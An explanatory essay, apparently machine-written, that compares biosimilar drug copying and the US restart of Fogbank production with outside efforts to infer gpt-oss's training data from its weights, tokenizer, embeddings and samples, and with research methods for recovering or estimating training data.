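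Researchers still disagree about the cause. The company's investigators blamed the rubber stoppers in its prefilled syringes. They thought the detergent had drawn chemicals out of the rubber, and that these chemicals had provoked the immune system. Other researchers suggested that the detergent formed tiny clusters with several hormone molecules on each, or that the hormone clumped more easily without albumin, especially if the syringes got warm. The company switched to coated stoppers, hospitals refrigerated the drug more carefully, and many doctors began injecting it into a vein instead of under the skin. Cases became much rarer, but because these changes came close together, researchers can't tell from the drop which one mattered most.

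The rates are also inconclusive. Even Eprex with albumin had about 30 times as many cases per patient-year as Epogen. Part of this gap may be due to how doctors gave the drugs, because American dialysis patients mostly received theirs through a vein.

Sandoz later had a similar problem with its own copy of the hormone. During a trial of injections under the skin, two patients developed antibodies that neutralised erythropoietin. *Tungsten-Induced Denaturation and Aggregation of Epoetin Alfa* (Seidl et al., 2012) traced the likely cause to tungsten in the syringes. The syringe manufacturer had used hot tungsten pins to shape the channel for the needle, and traces of the metal could make the hormone clump. This problem could have occurred even if Sandoz had matched every sugar on the original hormone.

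### Cost and the FDA's 2025 draft

The US Federal Trade Commission estimated in 2009 that a biosimilar would take eight to ten years and $100 million to $200 million to develop, while an ordinary generic would take three to five years and $1 million to $5 million. The US administration argues that these high costs are why biosimilars face less competition than generics, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Proposes To Eliminate Comparative Clinical Efficiency Studies for Biosimilars* (2025).

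One expensive step is a comparative efficacy study, a trial that checks whether the copy works as well as the original in patients. The FDA historically required these studies (Menichiello, 2025, *FDA Releases Draft Guidance To Accelerate Biosimilar Development*). In October 2025, the agency proposed dropping the requirement in many cases in its draft guidance *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025). The agency said such a study takes one to three years and costs $24 million on average. This cost is between an eighth and a quarter of the Federal Trade Commission's estimate of the total development cost, so even without the study, biosimilars would still cost far more to develop than generics.

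The proposal applies only if the product is highly purified, laboratories can characterise it well, and a study of drug levels in people's blood is feasible, according to Drug Topics' *FDA Releases Biosimilar Guidance Pushing to Streamline Development* (2025). The FDA also wants scientists to understand in general how the product's measurable properties relate to its effect in patients. A company copying a drug injected into the eye might still need an efficacy study, because blood levels are a poor guide to how such a drug works.

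The FDA called this a major update, but it had been reducing the need for such trials for years, as Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* points out. Eckford's *FDA draft guidance on biosimilars offers "regulatory relief"* (2025) reports that European regulators had published a similar draft that April. The American guidance was still a draft in March 2026.

The scientific case for the change is that laboratory tests are often better than trials at finding small differences. Doctors usually give enough of a drug to get most of its possible effect, and at that level a small loss of strength barely shows. A simple model of this is

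share of full effect = dose / (dose + *K*)

where *K* is the dose that produces half the full effect. If the usual dose is nine times *K*, patients get 90% of the effect. With a copy that is 20% weaker, they still get 88%. A laboratory can test the two on cells at a dose equal to *K*, where the effect would fall from 50% to 44%, and repeat the test as often as necessary.

Patients also vary much more than cells in a dish. Suppose a drug works in half of patients, and a trial has to rule out a difference of five percentage points. The Federal Aviation Administration's formula for copied aircraft parts, with the error risks from its example, gives about 1,700 patients in each group. Many biosimilar trials have only a few hundred patients.

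Trials can still detect real differences. Samsung Bioepis tested its copy of Herceptin in about 800 women with early breast cancer. After drug treatment, 52% of those on the copy had no invasive cancer left in the breast, compared with 42% of those on Herceptin. The company thinks part of this gap came from the weaker Herceptin batches that Kim and colleagues had found. If so, the trial detected a change in Herceptin itself, although laboratory tests had detected it too.

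Neither method is likely to catch a reaction as rare as the one to Eprex. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, the expected number of cases in a trial that followed 500 patients for a year is 0.09. Most of the protection against such reactions therefore has to come from monitoring after approval, and the FDA loses little of it by dropping efficacy trials.

A copier can now do without these trials partly because instruments have improved, and partly because doctors and scientists have spent decades learning which properties of these medicines matter, largely by using and studying the originals. A company copying a new kind of biological medicine could measure it just as precisely and still not know which differences to worry about.

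### Restarting Fogbank production

The US government classifies what Fogbank is and what it does in a warhead, but its effort to make more of the material is publicly documented, mainly in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles, and needed new Fogbank for it. The facilities that made Fogbank had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant was still standing. The government had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

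The NNSA recognised Fogbank as one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to build a new factory early, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop an alternative material. All three efforts went badly. The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other warheads. When work resumed in 2004, staff learned that certain techniques greatly affected the material's quality, but they did fewer experiments than planned.

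The factory was supposed to start in March 2005, which would have left two years for practice, but it opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing facility at the Y-12 site in Tennessee in 30 years, and the contractor and the NNSA disagreed about which safety rules applied. The NNSA had dropped the alternative material early on because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Its own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against relying on past success in this way.

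The Navy had good reason to prefer Fogbank, because the material had a record in nuclear tests. The United States stopped conducting those tests in 1992, and computer models in 2000 couldn't show conclusively that a substitute would behave the same way.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and factories. It still missed its September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished warhead, which it finished a year later.

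The GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. Fixing the production problems took $22 million, and developing the alternative material took $23 million. The other $24 million kept the warhead assembly plant in Texas on standby. Some accounts give $92 million because they count the cost of the alternative material twice.

The GAO mostly blames management, noting that the factory opened a year late and the warhead was delayed by almost exactly as long. More time would have helped, but the staff would still have had to discover something that the old records didn't contain.

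### An impurity that nobody had controlled

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is responsible for the W76's nuclear design, explained the problem in "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", a 2009 article in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal*. The new team had run into production failures similar to some that the original makers had noted. Investigators traced the failures to purification. The old method left behind an impurity that subtly changed the material's structure, and a later step depended on that change. The new method removed more of the impurity, which made the final product worse.

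The original makers had never documented, tested or controlled this effect. Once the new team understood it, they worked out how much of the impurity the process needed. They now add it in a separate step and monitor the amount.

The retired staff had used a purification method that happened to leave enough of the impurity. They had no skill for getting the amount right, so MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea of tacit knowledge doesn't quite fit this case. If the retired staff had come back, they might have insisted on the old method out of habit, and the product might have improved, but they could not have explained why. Better records might also have helped by accident, as long as nobody tried to improve the recorded method.

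The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. In questions and answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said that it had not lost the recipe and had met the difficulties to be expected when anyone starts making a complex material, though it conceded that retirements had complicated the work. The agency may be right about the recipe, since even a complete copy of the old instructions would not have mentioned what the impurity did. But its claim that it never forgot how to make Fogbank is hard to reconcile with an emergency programme that failed to make enough usable material in time.

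A chemist who compared good old Fogbank with bad new Fogbank might have found less of the impurity in the new material. But the two would probably have differed in other small ways too, and the chemist would have had to run experiments to find out which difference mattered.

Tests on the finished material did show in 2007 that the new batches were not good enough, even though nobody yet knew why. The NNSA says it has made Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, and that the new material meets its design requirements and is "as good as, if not better than" the old. Without nuclear tests, the NNSA has to rely on those requirements and on computer models. This is less direct evidence than a biosimilar maker gets from giving its product to patients.

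In the debate over whether to build new warheads, some officials and commentators had cited the trouble with Fogbank as evidence that the United States could not keep refurbishing old designs forever. *Curating the Stockpile*, by Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a group that favours disarmament, uses the Los Alamos article to argue the opposite, that the government only had to put some effort into making Fogbank again. The recovery supports this view for Fogbank, but it is weaker evidence about other materials, because the NNSA still had a pilot plant and national laboratories to help it, and the next missing detail might be harder to find.

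### Equivalent products from different processes

The biosimilar makers succeeded with different cells and their own processes, while the NNSA at first failed when it tried to repeat the original process. A biosimilar maker expects its product to differ from the original, so it measures many properties, adjusts the process and measures again. The NNSA thought it already had a working process and cut back the experiments that might have shown otherwise. Its staff also had little reason to suspect that cleaner material would be worse.

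Biosimilar makers also have an easier task in some ways. They can buy new batches of the original, hire people who have made similar proteins and draw on a large published literature, whereas nobody publishes papers on how to make Fogbank. If the NNSA had cared only about having a material that worked, it might have done better to develop the alternative from the start, but it would then have had to convince the Navy to accept it without a nuclear test.

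Makers may not fully understand their own process even when the product is a small molecule with a known formula. In 1998, capsules of ritonavir, an HIV drug from the American company Abbott, began failing a routine test of how well they dissolved. The same molecules had started to pack into a different, less soluble crystal that Abbott had not seen before. Tiny amounts of the new crystal could seed more of it, and Abbott's process had worked for about two years only because no such seed had formed in the factory. Once one did, Abbott soon had trouble making the old form at all. It had to take the capsules off the market and give patients a liquid version until it developed a new capsule.

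## What OpenAI's gpt-oss weights disclosed about their training

In August 2025 OpenAI published two language models for anyone to download, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI kept the training data private and described its methods only briefly, so people outside the company began examining the model files, much as TechInsights examines a chip. They found some things that OpenAI had not mentioned, but several of their conclusions depend on settings that only OpenAI knows.

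### What the files and the model card contain

According to NVIDIA's *GPT OSS 120B*, an uncompressed copy of the larger model has 116,829,156,672 weights, stored in 615 tables of numbers called tensors. Each of the model's 36 layers has its own version of the same 17 tensors, and the other three are outside the layers. About 98% of the weights belong to small networks called "experts". Each layer has 128 experts but uses only four at a time.

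OpenAI stored the experts' weights in a compressed format called MXFP4, in which each weight takes one of 16 values and every 32 weights share a scale. The stored weights are therefore rounded, and the file doesn't contain any more precise values that OpenAI's software may have kept during training.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives some facts about training that nobody could get from the weights. The models were trained on "trillions of tokens" (words or parts of words), with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge up to June 2024. OpenAI removed harmful material from the data, especially on dangerous biology, partly with filters built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours of computing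 on NVIDIA's H100 chips.

The chip-hours allow a rough estimate of the amount of training data. An NVIDIA training setup for the same architecture processes 1,966 tokens a second on each H100. At that speed, 2.1 million hours would cover about 15 trillion tokens. But OpenAI wrote its own optimised code and may have been several times faster, or it may have spent many of the hours on reinforcement learning. The estimate is consistent with "trillions" but doesn't narrow the range much.

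### A weight file without documentation

Someone who had only the weights could work out much of the architecture. Participants in the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture* point out that a weight file lists each tensor's size and usually a helpful name. In gpt-oss, one table has 201,088 rows and 2,880 columns, which suggests a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, each represented by 2,880 numbers.

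Some table sizes are consistent with more than one design. Each layer uses several "attention heads" to draw on earlier text, and a table with 4,096 outputs could serve 64 heads of 64 numbers each or 32 heads of 128. But gpt-oss also stores one extra number for each head, and the list of these in every layer has 64 entries, so each layer has 64 heads.

The tensors' sizes don't show that a layer uses four experts at a time, or that half the layers look back only 128 tokens. The finder would have to try different settings and keep those that predict ordinary text best. A trial takes minutes, so mistakes would show up about as quickly as in a miswired gunsight. The search gets much harder if several settings are wrong at once, or if the developer invented something. OpenAI, for example, calls its version of one standard function in the experts "unconventional". One participant in the discussion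 guessed that the work could take from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how much was new. That range is too wide to be useful, but it is believable that the effort would depend on novelty. A thief who could steal the weights could probably steal some of the code too.

| Fact about gpt-oss-120b | From the weights alone | From OpenAI's documents |
|---|---|---|
| 36 layers, 201,088 tokens | Read off | Stated |
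| Four experts at a time | Inferred by trial | Stated |
| Knowledge up to June 2024 | Inferred by asking about events | Stated |
| 2.1 million chip-hours | Absent | Stated |
| Number of training tokens | Absent | "Trillions" |
| Sources and proportions of data | Partly inferred | Broad subjects only |
| Learning rates, abandoned runs | Absent | Absent |

### Evidence in the tokenizer

A model can't use text until a tokenizer has split it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokenizer first, from a sample of text, using a method called byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single bytes, merges the most common adjacent pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough. The finished tokenizer contains all these merges in order.

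Each merge is therefore a small piece of evidence about the sample. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which is common in computer code and rare elsewhere. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) counted pairs in sample texts from many languages, then calculated which proportions of those languages would make each merge the most frequent pair at its turn. The method was very accurate on tokenizers they had built from known mixtures. They estimated that 39% of the sample for GPT-4o's tokenizer was non-English text.

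The gpt-oss models use the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, with some extra tokens for formatting chats, and its vocabulary contains many spam phrases. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had experts label every Chinese token of more than two characters. The experts classed 773, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly by online gambling and pornography. The tokenizer for the older GPT-4 had none. Such phrases can come from respectable pages. In a public dataset, the team found a Chinese news site with spam at the top and bottom, where a single gambling token appeared 67 times.

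Anyone can see the spam in the vocabulary, and the 39% is a well-tested inference. But both describe the text that OpenAI used to build a tokenizer for GPT-4o, more than a year before it released gpt-oss. OpenAI could have cleaned the data before training the model. Zhang and colleagues also estimated that pages related to one Japanese pornographic actress made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese training data, but they acknowledge that they cannot check this.

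### The lengths of the embeddings

When a model receives a token, it looks up that token's row in a table. This row is the token's embedding, and in gpt-oss it has 2,880 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₂₈₈₀. Its length is

√(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*₂₈₈₀²)

Training changes a row in this table when its token occurs in the text, so the rows of unused tokens should look different from the others. In September 2025 a researcher outside OpenAI published a histogram of all the row lengths.

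About 936 tokens formed a separate group with embedding lengths of around 2. Most were tokens that OpenAI had reserved and apparently never used. Others stood for bytes that, as *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) explains, never occur in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The oddest was a five-byte token that seems to be one Chinese word, half in an older encoding and half in UTF-8. We can firmly infer that these tokens hardly ever occurred in training, because there are independent reasons to expect that of nearly all of them. Land and Bartolo had also compared embedding lengths with token counts in OLMo, a model with public training data, and found a strong correlation across all frequencies.

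The English tokens with the longest embeddings were " accordingly" (247), " code" (244) and others common in reasoning or programming. The researcher suggested either that reinforcement learning on code came last and the other embeddings then shrank slightly, or that training changes the embeddings of reasoning words in unusually large steps. These are guesses, and they add little to OpenAI's own statement that it used reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics.

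The longest embeddings in other scripts were harder to explain. They included words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and Chinese phrases from gambling and adult sites, which had lengths of about 200. If these tokens had never occurred in training, they should have been in the group near 2. But their length doesn't prove that they were common. In GPT-2, many of the tokens with the longest embeddings are rare, according to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026).

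A reader of the analysis objected that an embedding's length has many causes, which only controlled experiments could separate. A later study of gpt-oss supports this objection. The model uses another table, with one row per token, to choose what to write next. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) scored each row in this output table by how strongly it takes part in the table's main patterns. The average score was 9.95. Reserved tokens scored lowest, at about 0.63, and Chinese lottery spam scored only about 0.87. The same sort of token can look prominent in the input table and almost unused in the output table. This may be because OpenAI's models learned to take in these phrases but seldom had to produce them, though nobody has tested this.

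Miyashita also found groups of related tokens in the output table, including software terms, the vocabulary of formal specifications, and Chinese characters. These groups are easy to confirm, but how much training text they represent is much less certain. Land and Bartolo explain that rarely used tokens also end up close together in an output table, because training pushes them all in much the same direction. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports a similar effect in Google's Gemma 3, where 99 deliberately unused tokens have embeddings more alike than those of ordinary tokens. In Gemma 2, the most tightly clustered group consists of English words with the old long *s*. Miyashita infers that Google used a large volume of historical documents, but the cluster could also mean that it used very few.

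### Asking the models about spam

The September 2025 researcher next tested how the models responded to the spam tokens. GPT-5's weights are secret, but it uses the same vocabulary as gpt-oss, so the gpt-oss embeddings could help pick tokens to try on it. When asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", GPT-5 answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam, an Indian language. It had evidently learned something about the word's meaning but could not reproduce the word.

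The main test used about 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings. The researcher asked three versions of GPT-5 and both gpt-oss models to translate each token and name its language, four times per token. Claude 4, a model from another company, served as a control and always answered correctly. Of the 49 tokens in the published table, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and gpt-oss-120b got 10. Another 11 tokens were never answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Each of the five models recognised a phrase meaning "watch explicit videos for free" in at least two of its four tries.

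A model can't translate a token whose embedding is still random, so consistently correct translations are good evidence that the token occurred in training, but weaker evidence of where it came from. The researcher concluded that the model was "trained on phrases from adult websites". Those phrases could have come from the websites themselves or from other sources. Some also appear on GitHub, a site for sharing code, both in spam and in lists of terms for moderators to block.

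To test whether GitHub was a source, the researcher compared how often each phrase appeared there with how many correct answers the models gave for it. The rank correlation was 0.448, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. The researcher called this weak evidence, because a phrase that is common on GitHub is probably common elsewhere too. A comparison with counts from the wider web might have helped distinguish GitHub from other possible sources.

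A wrong answer is also hard to interpret, because the token may never have occurred in the training data, or only in lists of spam that gave no clue to its meaning. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could explain 88% of normal Chinese tokens but only 44% of polluted ones. They suspect that the polluted tokens were common in the first stage of training and missing from later stages.

### Counting training steps from unused tokens

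The researcher also suggested using the group of unused tokens to estimate how many steps OpenAI's training took. Many developers use weight decay, in which the software shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If nothing else changes an unused embedding, its length after training is approximately

*L* = *L*₀ × exp(−*λ* × Σ*η*)

*L*₀ is the starting length, *λ* is the decay rate, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Σ*η* is the sum of the learning rates over all steps.

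If an embedding has shrunk to a tenth of its starting length, *λ* × Σ*η* must be about 2.3. With a decay rate of 0.1, that takes about 230,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, or 115,000 steps at 0.0002. As with the hardness of tempered steel, the measurement determines only a combination, in this case the product of the decay rate and the summed learning rates.

The formula works well when the training recipe is public. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, tested it on OLMoE, an open model trained for about 1.2 million steps. They calculated from the published settings that *λ* × Σ*η* should be 26 to 27. The unused embeddings had shrunk to about three trillionths, which corresponds to 26.3.

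For gpt-oss, even the starting length is unknown. If the random starting values are centred on zero with a standard deviation of *s*, a row of 2,880 numbers starts with a length of about 54 × *s*. OpenAI's configuration file for the smaller model, whose rows are equally long, gives 0.02 for *s*, although this may be only the software's default. In that case the embeddings started at about 1.1, and decay can't explain their growth to 2. If *s* was 1, another common default, they started at about 54 and *λ* × Σ*η* is about 3.3. With the decay rate of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, that would mean 330,000 steps. If *s* was about 0.037, they started at about 2, so there was no decay and the number of steps can't be worked out from the length.

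The variation in lengths within the group can't be used to calculate *s*, although the researcher hoped it could. Decay shrinks the average length and the standard deviation by the same factor, so for rows of this size the standard deviation is always about 1.3% of the average. Measuring this ratio would be a good way to check that training had not changed the rows except through decay.

The calculation also assumes that the input and output tables are separate. If a model uses one table for both, training keeps changing the rows of unused tokens, because the model has to learn not to produce those tokens. OpenAI's figures show that gpt-oss has two tables. A table of 201,088 by 2,880 has 579 million weights, and OpenAI gives 1.16 billion for the input and output tables together.

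Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it applied weight decay to the embeddings. OLMo 2's developers chose not to. The gpt-oss embeddings are very unlikely to have decayed as much as OLMoE's, because they would have had to start with a length of about 500 billion. The embedding lengths therefore rule out some training recipes, but they don't reveal the number of training steps.

### Text sampled from the model

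In August 2025, the AI researcher Jack Morris had gpt-oss-20b generate 10 million pieces of text without giving it a task, then mapped their topics. Most were mathematics or code, and hardly any resembled ordinary web pages or chatbot conversations. In many of the mathematics and code texts, the model made up a problem and tried to solve it. It attempted one programming puzzle about dominoes more than 5,000 times. Some passages began in English and drifted through Arabic, Russian or Chinese. Others contained what looked like leftovers from software that reads scanned pages, and Morris suggested that OpenAI had trained on scanned books.

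The mathematics and code are strong evidence of what OpenAI emphasised late in training, and they are consistent with the model card. They are poor evidence of the mix of text used in the first stage, since later training can change what a model tends to write without erasing what it learned earlier. Ordinary web pages could have made up most of the training text and still barely show up in such a sample. The evidence for scanned books is weaker, because fragments like these also appear on web pages.

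OpenAI has not published the base model for gpt-oss, the version from before reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't compare the two to tell which stage of training produced the patterns they find. Some systematic attempts to recover training data use such a comparison. Miyashita compared small models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba with their base models and found that later training had left the output table of Google's model almost unchanged but had substantially rearranged the table in Alibaba's.

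## Experiments in recovering training data from weights

Outsiders can't check most of their guesses about gpt-oss's training data. Other researchers study models whose training data they know, often because they trained the models themselves, so they can compare the data they recover with the real data. Their methods recover fine-tuning data much better than data from the first and largest stage of training, mainly because the weights can hold only a small fraction of the text used to train a base model.

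### How much a model can memorise

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on strings of random tokens. Random strings have no grammar or facts in them, so a model can predict one better than chance only by memorising some of it. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and it takes 704 bits to write one down. If a trained model gives a string the probability *p*, someone who has the model needs only about −log₂ *p* bits to record it. The model has memorised the difference:

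memorised bits = 704 + log₂ *p*

A model that has learned nothing about the string assigns it a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ and has memorised zero bits. If training raises the probability to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the model has memorised 704 − 100 = 604 bits.

As the researchers added more strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

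At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights can memorise about 3.6 GB. Meta trained its Llama 3 model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, so the model could memorise only about one bit for every 520 tokens. At four characters per token, the training data would be about 60 TB of plain text, though Morris and colleagues put it at 7 TB, presumably compressed.

The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is not settled. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* reports estimates of 2 to 4 bits. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that earlier researchers trained their models too briefly and didn't tune the training settings enough. They trained tiny models on up to 49,920 invented facts, showing them each fact up to 40,000 times, and found that the number of facts a model could learn grew exponentially with its width. Large models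 might therefore be able to hold more than 3.6 bits per weight, although developers repeat most of their data far fewer than 40,000 times. But the size of the file sets a hard limit. At 16 bits per weight, 8 billion weights take up 16 GB, a tiny fraction of the training data.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on web text with duplicates removed. Once there was more text than a model could memorise, it began to learn general patterns and retained less about individual passages. With enough text, the models completed passages from the training data no more often than passages they had never seen. A common test for whether a passage was in the training data, based on how well the model predicts it, also did no better than guessing. The researchers expect this test to fail on all current language models, because developers train them on so much text. These results are for an average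 passage that occurs once, but a lot of text on the web occurs many times.

### Books and other repeated text

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They cut each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave each model the first 50 tokens of each passage, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%, which requires an average probability of about 87% per token.

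The table shows how much of two novels the models could reproduce in this way with a probability of at least 1%. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3 on average, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. When the researchers gave it the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it wrote out a nearly perfect copy. They also tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. In one of these books, every passage had a probability below a trillionth of the 0.1% threshold, except for the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

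At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3.1 70B could hold about 31 GB, enough for many novels, since each takes up less than a megabyte. Researchers don't fully understand why it memorised these, but the most likely reason is repetition, because popular books appear on the web in many copies and quotations.

Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, had OLMo 3 32B and Comma, a model trained on openly licensed text, write without a prompt. Much of the training text the models reproduced was software licences, code and templates, which occur in many documents. To confirm this for OLMo 3, the researchers had to build a 52 TB index of its training data. The programming puzzle that gpt-oss-20b attempted more than 5,000 times may also have been common in its training data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

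Memorised passages are very good evidence that a text was in the training data, but weaker evidence of where the developer got it. Microsoft did not train Phi 4 on whole copyrighted books, but the model could still complete a few passages of a book in Books3 because they were quotations from the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama.

In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) developed a more sensitive test for text that a model has not memorised word for word. They give the model the beginning of a candidate text and use reinforcement learning to reward continuations that resemble the rest of the text. If the text was in the training data, the model should learn to reconstruct it more easily.

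The test's score is how often it ranks a text from the training data above one from outside it, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 98.4% at telling which of two AI models had written the worked solutions used to fine-tune a third, but the solutions may have differed in style, which would make this easier. It scored only 60.6% on Wikipedia articles chosen so that their dates would not reveal which were in the training data. The test also works only on texts that the investigator already has and suspects were in the training data.

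### Choosing substitute data with SELECT

Fine-tuning data should be easier to recover because there is often less than a gigabyte of it, and some developers publish both the base model and the fine-tuned one. Subtracting the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's shows how fine-tuning changed each weight. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (June 2025), Morris, Yin and colleagues used this difference to pick training texts from a public collection, a method they called SELECT.

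Let *θ*₀ be the list of weights in the base model and *θ*₁ the list in the fine-tuned model. One small training step on a text *x* would change the base model's weights by a list of amounts *u*(*x*). These are proportional to the gradient, which shows how the model's error on the text depends on each weight, with the sign reversed. SELECT looks for a set of texts *B* whose combined changes point from the base model towards the fine-tuned one:

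choose *B* to maximise Σ *u*(*x*) · (*θ*₁ − *θ*₀), summed over the texts *x* in *B*

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The total is large when training on a text would move the weights in a similar direction to fine-tuning.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and fine-tuning raised the first by 3 and the second by 1. Text A would raise only the first weight, by 1, so it scores 3. Text B would raise only the second, by 1, so it scores 1. If the program took the four highest-scoring texts, it might take four like A, which would change the weights by 4 and 0. Three like A and one like B would change them by 3 and 1, as fine-tuning did, although their total score is lower.

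When Morris and colleagues took only the highest-scoring texts, they got many similar ones, and the results were worse than with texts picked at random. SELECT therefore adds texts one at a time and considers the direction of their combined changes to the weights.

To test SELECT, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 medium (355 million weights) on 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: sorting news stories by topic (AG News), sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes (DBPedia), and telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones (IMDB). They then set these examples aside and had each fine-tuned model label 10,000 Wikipedia passages. SELECT chose 1,000 of the passages, and the researchers trained the base model on those. The table shows how often the resulting models gave the right answer.

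| Task | Random passages | Passages chosen by SELECT | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |

SELECT closed almost two-thirds of the gap between random passages and the real data on AG News, but only about 40% on DBPedia and a third on IMDB. The fine-tuned model had also labelled the random passages, so some of what the new models learned came from those labels and not from comparing weights.

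The Wikipedia passages that SELECT chose taught the model much of what the real news stories had taught it, but they were hardly more like those stories than random passages were. On a measure of the distance between two collections of text, the random passages scored 1.11 and the chosen ones 1.07. The distance fell to about 0.69 once the researchers had replaced all the chosen passages with real examples.

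The method also depends on having a suitable collection to choose from. With 100,000 candidate texts, a model trained on selected Wikipedia passages reached 59.4% on DBPedia, while one trained on selected film reviews reached 11.3%. Someone who doesn't know what a model was fine-tuned for would have to guess which collection to use, or search a much larger and more varied one.

Morris and colleagues also tried SELECT on two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion weights, which they had fine-tuned on general text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For the larger model, perplexity was 3.31 with random texts, 2.30 with SELECT's texts and 2.01 with the real data. But for the smaller model, choosing the most predictable texts gave 2.63, almost the same as SELECT's 2.61.

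SELECT requires the base model, and its developers assume that the user also knows details of the training, such as the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights). Knowing the optimiser may not be essential, since SELECT gave better results than random selection with all nine combinations of optimisers that the researchers tried for the original training and the retraining.

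### Estimating the proportions of the data

A copier may care less about individual texts than about the data mixture, the proportions in which a developer combined different kinds of text. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, try to estimate it for fine-tuned models. It would help to have checkpoints, copies of the weights saved during training, but developers rarely publish them. WARP approximates them by mixing the base and fine-tuned weights:

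*θ*(*a*) = (1 − *a*) × *θ*₀ + *a* × *θ*₁

Here *a* runs from near 0, close to the base model, to near 1, close to the fine-tuned one. At each of 15 points along this line, WARP calculates how strongly sample texts would push the weights towards the fine-tuned model, and averages the results for each category. Texts from a category that was common in the fine-tuning data should push harder. In the more accurate version of WARP, a small neural network then turns these averages into estimated proportions. The researchers train this network on models they fine-tuned with known mixtures.

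They tested WARP on BERT and the smallest GPT-2, two language models from 2018 and 2019. For each of four datasets, they fine-tuned both models on 40 different mixtures of 5,000 examples.

| Method | Average error, BERT | Average error, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing equal shares | 0.154 | 0.154 |
| Testing texts one by one and counting | 0.063 | 0.141 |
| WARP | 0.046 | 0.104 |

An error of 0.046 means the estimated share of each category was off by 4.6 percentage points on average. This is a good result for BERT, but some individual results were weaker. On a dataset with ten topics, WARP's error with GPT-2 was 0.064, only slightly better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares. With BERT, testing texts one by one gave better estimates than WARP on two of the four datasets.

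WARP needs the base model and labelled samples from the same source as the fine-tuning data. In these tests, the researchers knew the source and the categories and had to recover only the proportions. Huang and colleagues leave open whether WARP would work on large models, which developers usually fine-tune in several stages with different aims. A straight line between the first and last weights may poorly approximate a training path that changed direction several times.

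For the first stage of training, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, estimate the mixture from text that the model writes. They have the model write many passages in response to neutral prompts, sort the passages with a classifier, and correct for the classifier's known mistakes. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of computer code as code but also labels 10% of web pages as code. If it labels 26% of the model's passages as code, the real share *c* must satisfy

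0.9 × *c* + 0.1 × (1 − *c*) = 0.26

so *c* is 20%. LLMSurgeon does the same calculation for many categories at once.

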